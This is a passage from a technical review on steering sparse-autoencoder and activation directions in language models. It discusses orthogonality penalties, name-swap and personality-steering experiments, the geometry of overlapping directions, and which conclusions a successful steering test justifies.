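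The strictest penalty also had a drawback, because the autoencoder used only about two thirds as many features as it did without a penalty. Using fewer features hardly affects the minimum average overlap, but it means that steering one feature can disturb fewer others. Some of the benefit may therefore come from storing fewer concepts, as in Elimadi's experiments with adversarial training.

A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave similar results in 180 cases. Stricter penalties made it use the new name more often, and the two strictest made it drop the old name more reliably. Its accuracy was lower with stricter penalties, but not significantly.

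These experiments are good evidence that the strictest penalty made swaps more successful, but weaker evidence that it made them isolated. The answer to a word problem does not depend on whether the person is called Mike or David, so a correct answer shows only that the intervention did not do serious damage. A better test would be to steer features from both kinds of autoencoder and measure the effects on other concepts, such as tense and sentiment, as Mueller and colleagues did. It would also help to change something that should alter the answer, such as a quantity, and check that only the right parts of the solution change.

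### Whether perpendicular directions lose useful relations

If some overlap reflects how concepts relate, removing it could make a model worse. For example, *PERSONA* (2026) found that the steering directions for "nervous" and "careless" overlap, probably because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. A writer who steers a character towards nervousness may want some carelessness too.

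Experiments on personality traits have produced conflicting results. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making the trait directions strictly perpendicular reduced their dependence on each other but made steering much less effective. The paper suggests that this moved the directions away from the model's normal activity. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trained each new direction to account for the earlier interventions. The resulting directions were nearly perpendicular and allowed more independent control of several traits.

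*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) also found that perpendicular directions reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy, for example, were hard to separate. Even after the researchers made the two directions perpendicular, hardly any training examples appeared warm but not sycophantic, so it is hard to tell what warmth alone should look like.

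Geometry explains some of the loss of effectiveness. Suppose two directions dⱼ and dₖ overlap by c. Subtracting the shared part from dⱼ gives dⱼ − cdₖ, which no longer affects a readout along dₖ, but its effect on the readout along dⱼ falls from 1 to 1 − c². With an overlap of 0.6, only 64% of the effect remains, and restoring it fully takes 1.56 times the strength. Any feature that overlaps with dⱼ but not with dₖ then receives 1.56 times the original side effect. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction can be perpendicular to at most 2,303 independent others, so this method cannot protect all the features in a large dictionary.

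Retraining the model, as Miller and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem because later layers can adapt. Two concepts can also stay related without overlapping, since a later layer can learn a positive weight between "December" and "Christmas" even if their directions are perpendicular. But the model has to learn each of these weights, and stable accuracy on word problems does not show that it kept the automatic generalization that comes from overlap.

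Whether to remove an overlap therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change a name in a text will want to avoid side effects on other names. For related concepts, it would be safer to compare the effects of steering with what happens in texts where the concept occurs naturally. If carelessness rises more after steering than in ordinary texts about nervous people, the excess is probably cross-talk.

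### What to assume after a successful steering test

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the strength of the evidence they need, and the strongest claims require an intervention and a measurement of behaviour. A successful steering test provides this evidence only for the concept, strength and inputs tested. It does not show that the chosen direction is unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular directions to steering directions for formality, politeness and sentiment, which changed the effects of steering by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average.

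A convincing label for a feature doesn't show that steering it will work, so steering has to be tested directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.06 between how well a description predicted a feature's activity and how well steering that feature worked. With an added penalty on the autoencoder's weights, the correlation was still only 0.14.

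Effects at one strength can be a reasonable guide to nearby strengths. Ong and colleagues found that the effects of steering were nearly proportional to its strength within the range they chose for each behaviour to keep the text from degenerating. Strong steering can drastically change the layer's activity. In one test in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), subtracting 1,000 times a feature's direction made a Qwen model's activity vector 57% longer. The study used a random feature at the same strength as a control, which helps to separate the effect of a particular feature from that of a large disturbance.

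The effects of steering on one set of inputs are a poorer guide to its effects on other inputs. Duan measured the cosine similarity between the change that steering a feature made to the model's predictions on each text and the average change across texts. A similarity of 1 would mean the effect always had the same direction. It was between 0.80 and 0.88 in Pythia-70M but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts can also override steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently outweighed the steering directions.

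The table lists what a successful test justifies and what would justify going further.

| Question | Reasonable to assume | Not safe to assume | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other concepts | Steering can change the target concept | Other concepts stay the same, or only features with similar directions change | Measure a fixed list of other concepts in the output, both related and unrelated, and compare with random features at the same strength |
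| Several features at once | Nothing beyond the features tested separately | Separate effects add up, or additive effects are isolated | Steer pairs and compare with the sum of the single effects, then check each effect on every concept |
| Other strengths | Slightly weaker or stronger steering has a similar effect | The effect stays proportional, or a side effect absent at low strength stays absent | Test a range of strengths, and record the length of the activity and where the text starts to degrade |
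| Other inputs | Similar inputs from the same source respond similarly on average | Each input responds like the average, or the result holds for other topics and prompts | Test new inputs on which the feature is inactive, weak and strong, including inputs with several concepts and prompts that oppose the change |
| Later layers | The change reached the output that the test measured | A change in a probe's reading reaches the output, or an unchanged output means that nothing else changed inside | Measure features in several later layers as well as the final text, and repeat the test on tasks that use those features |
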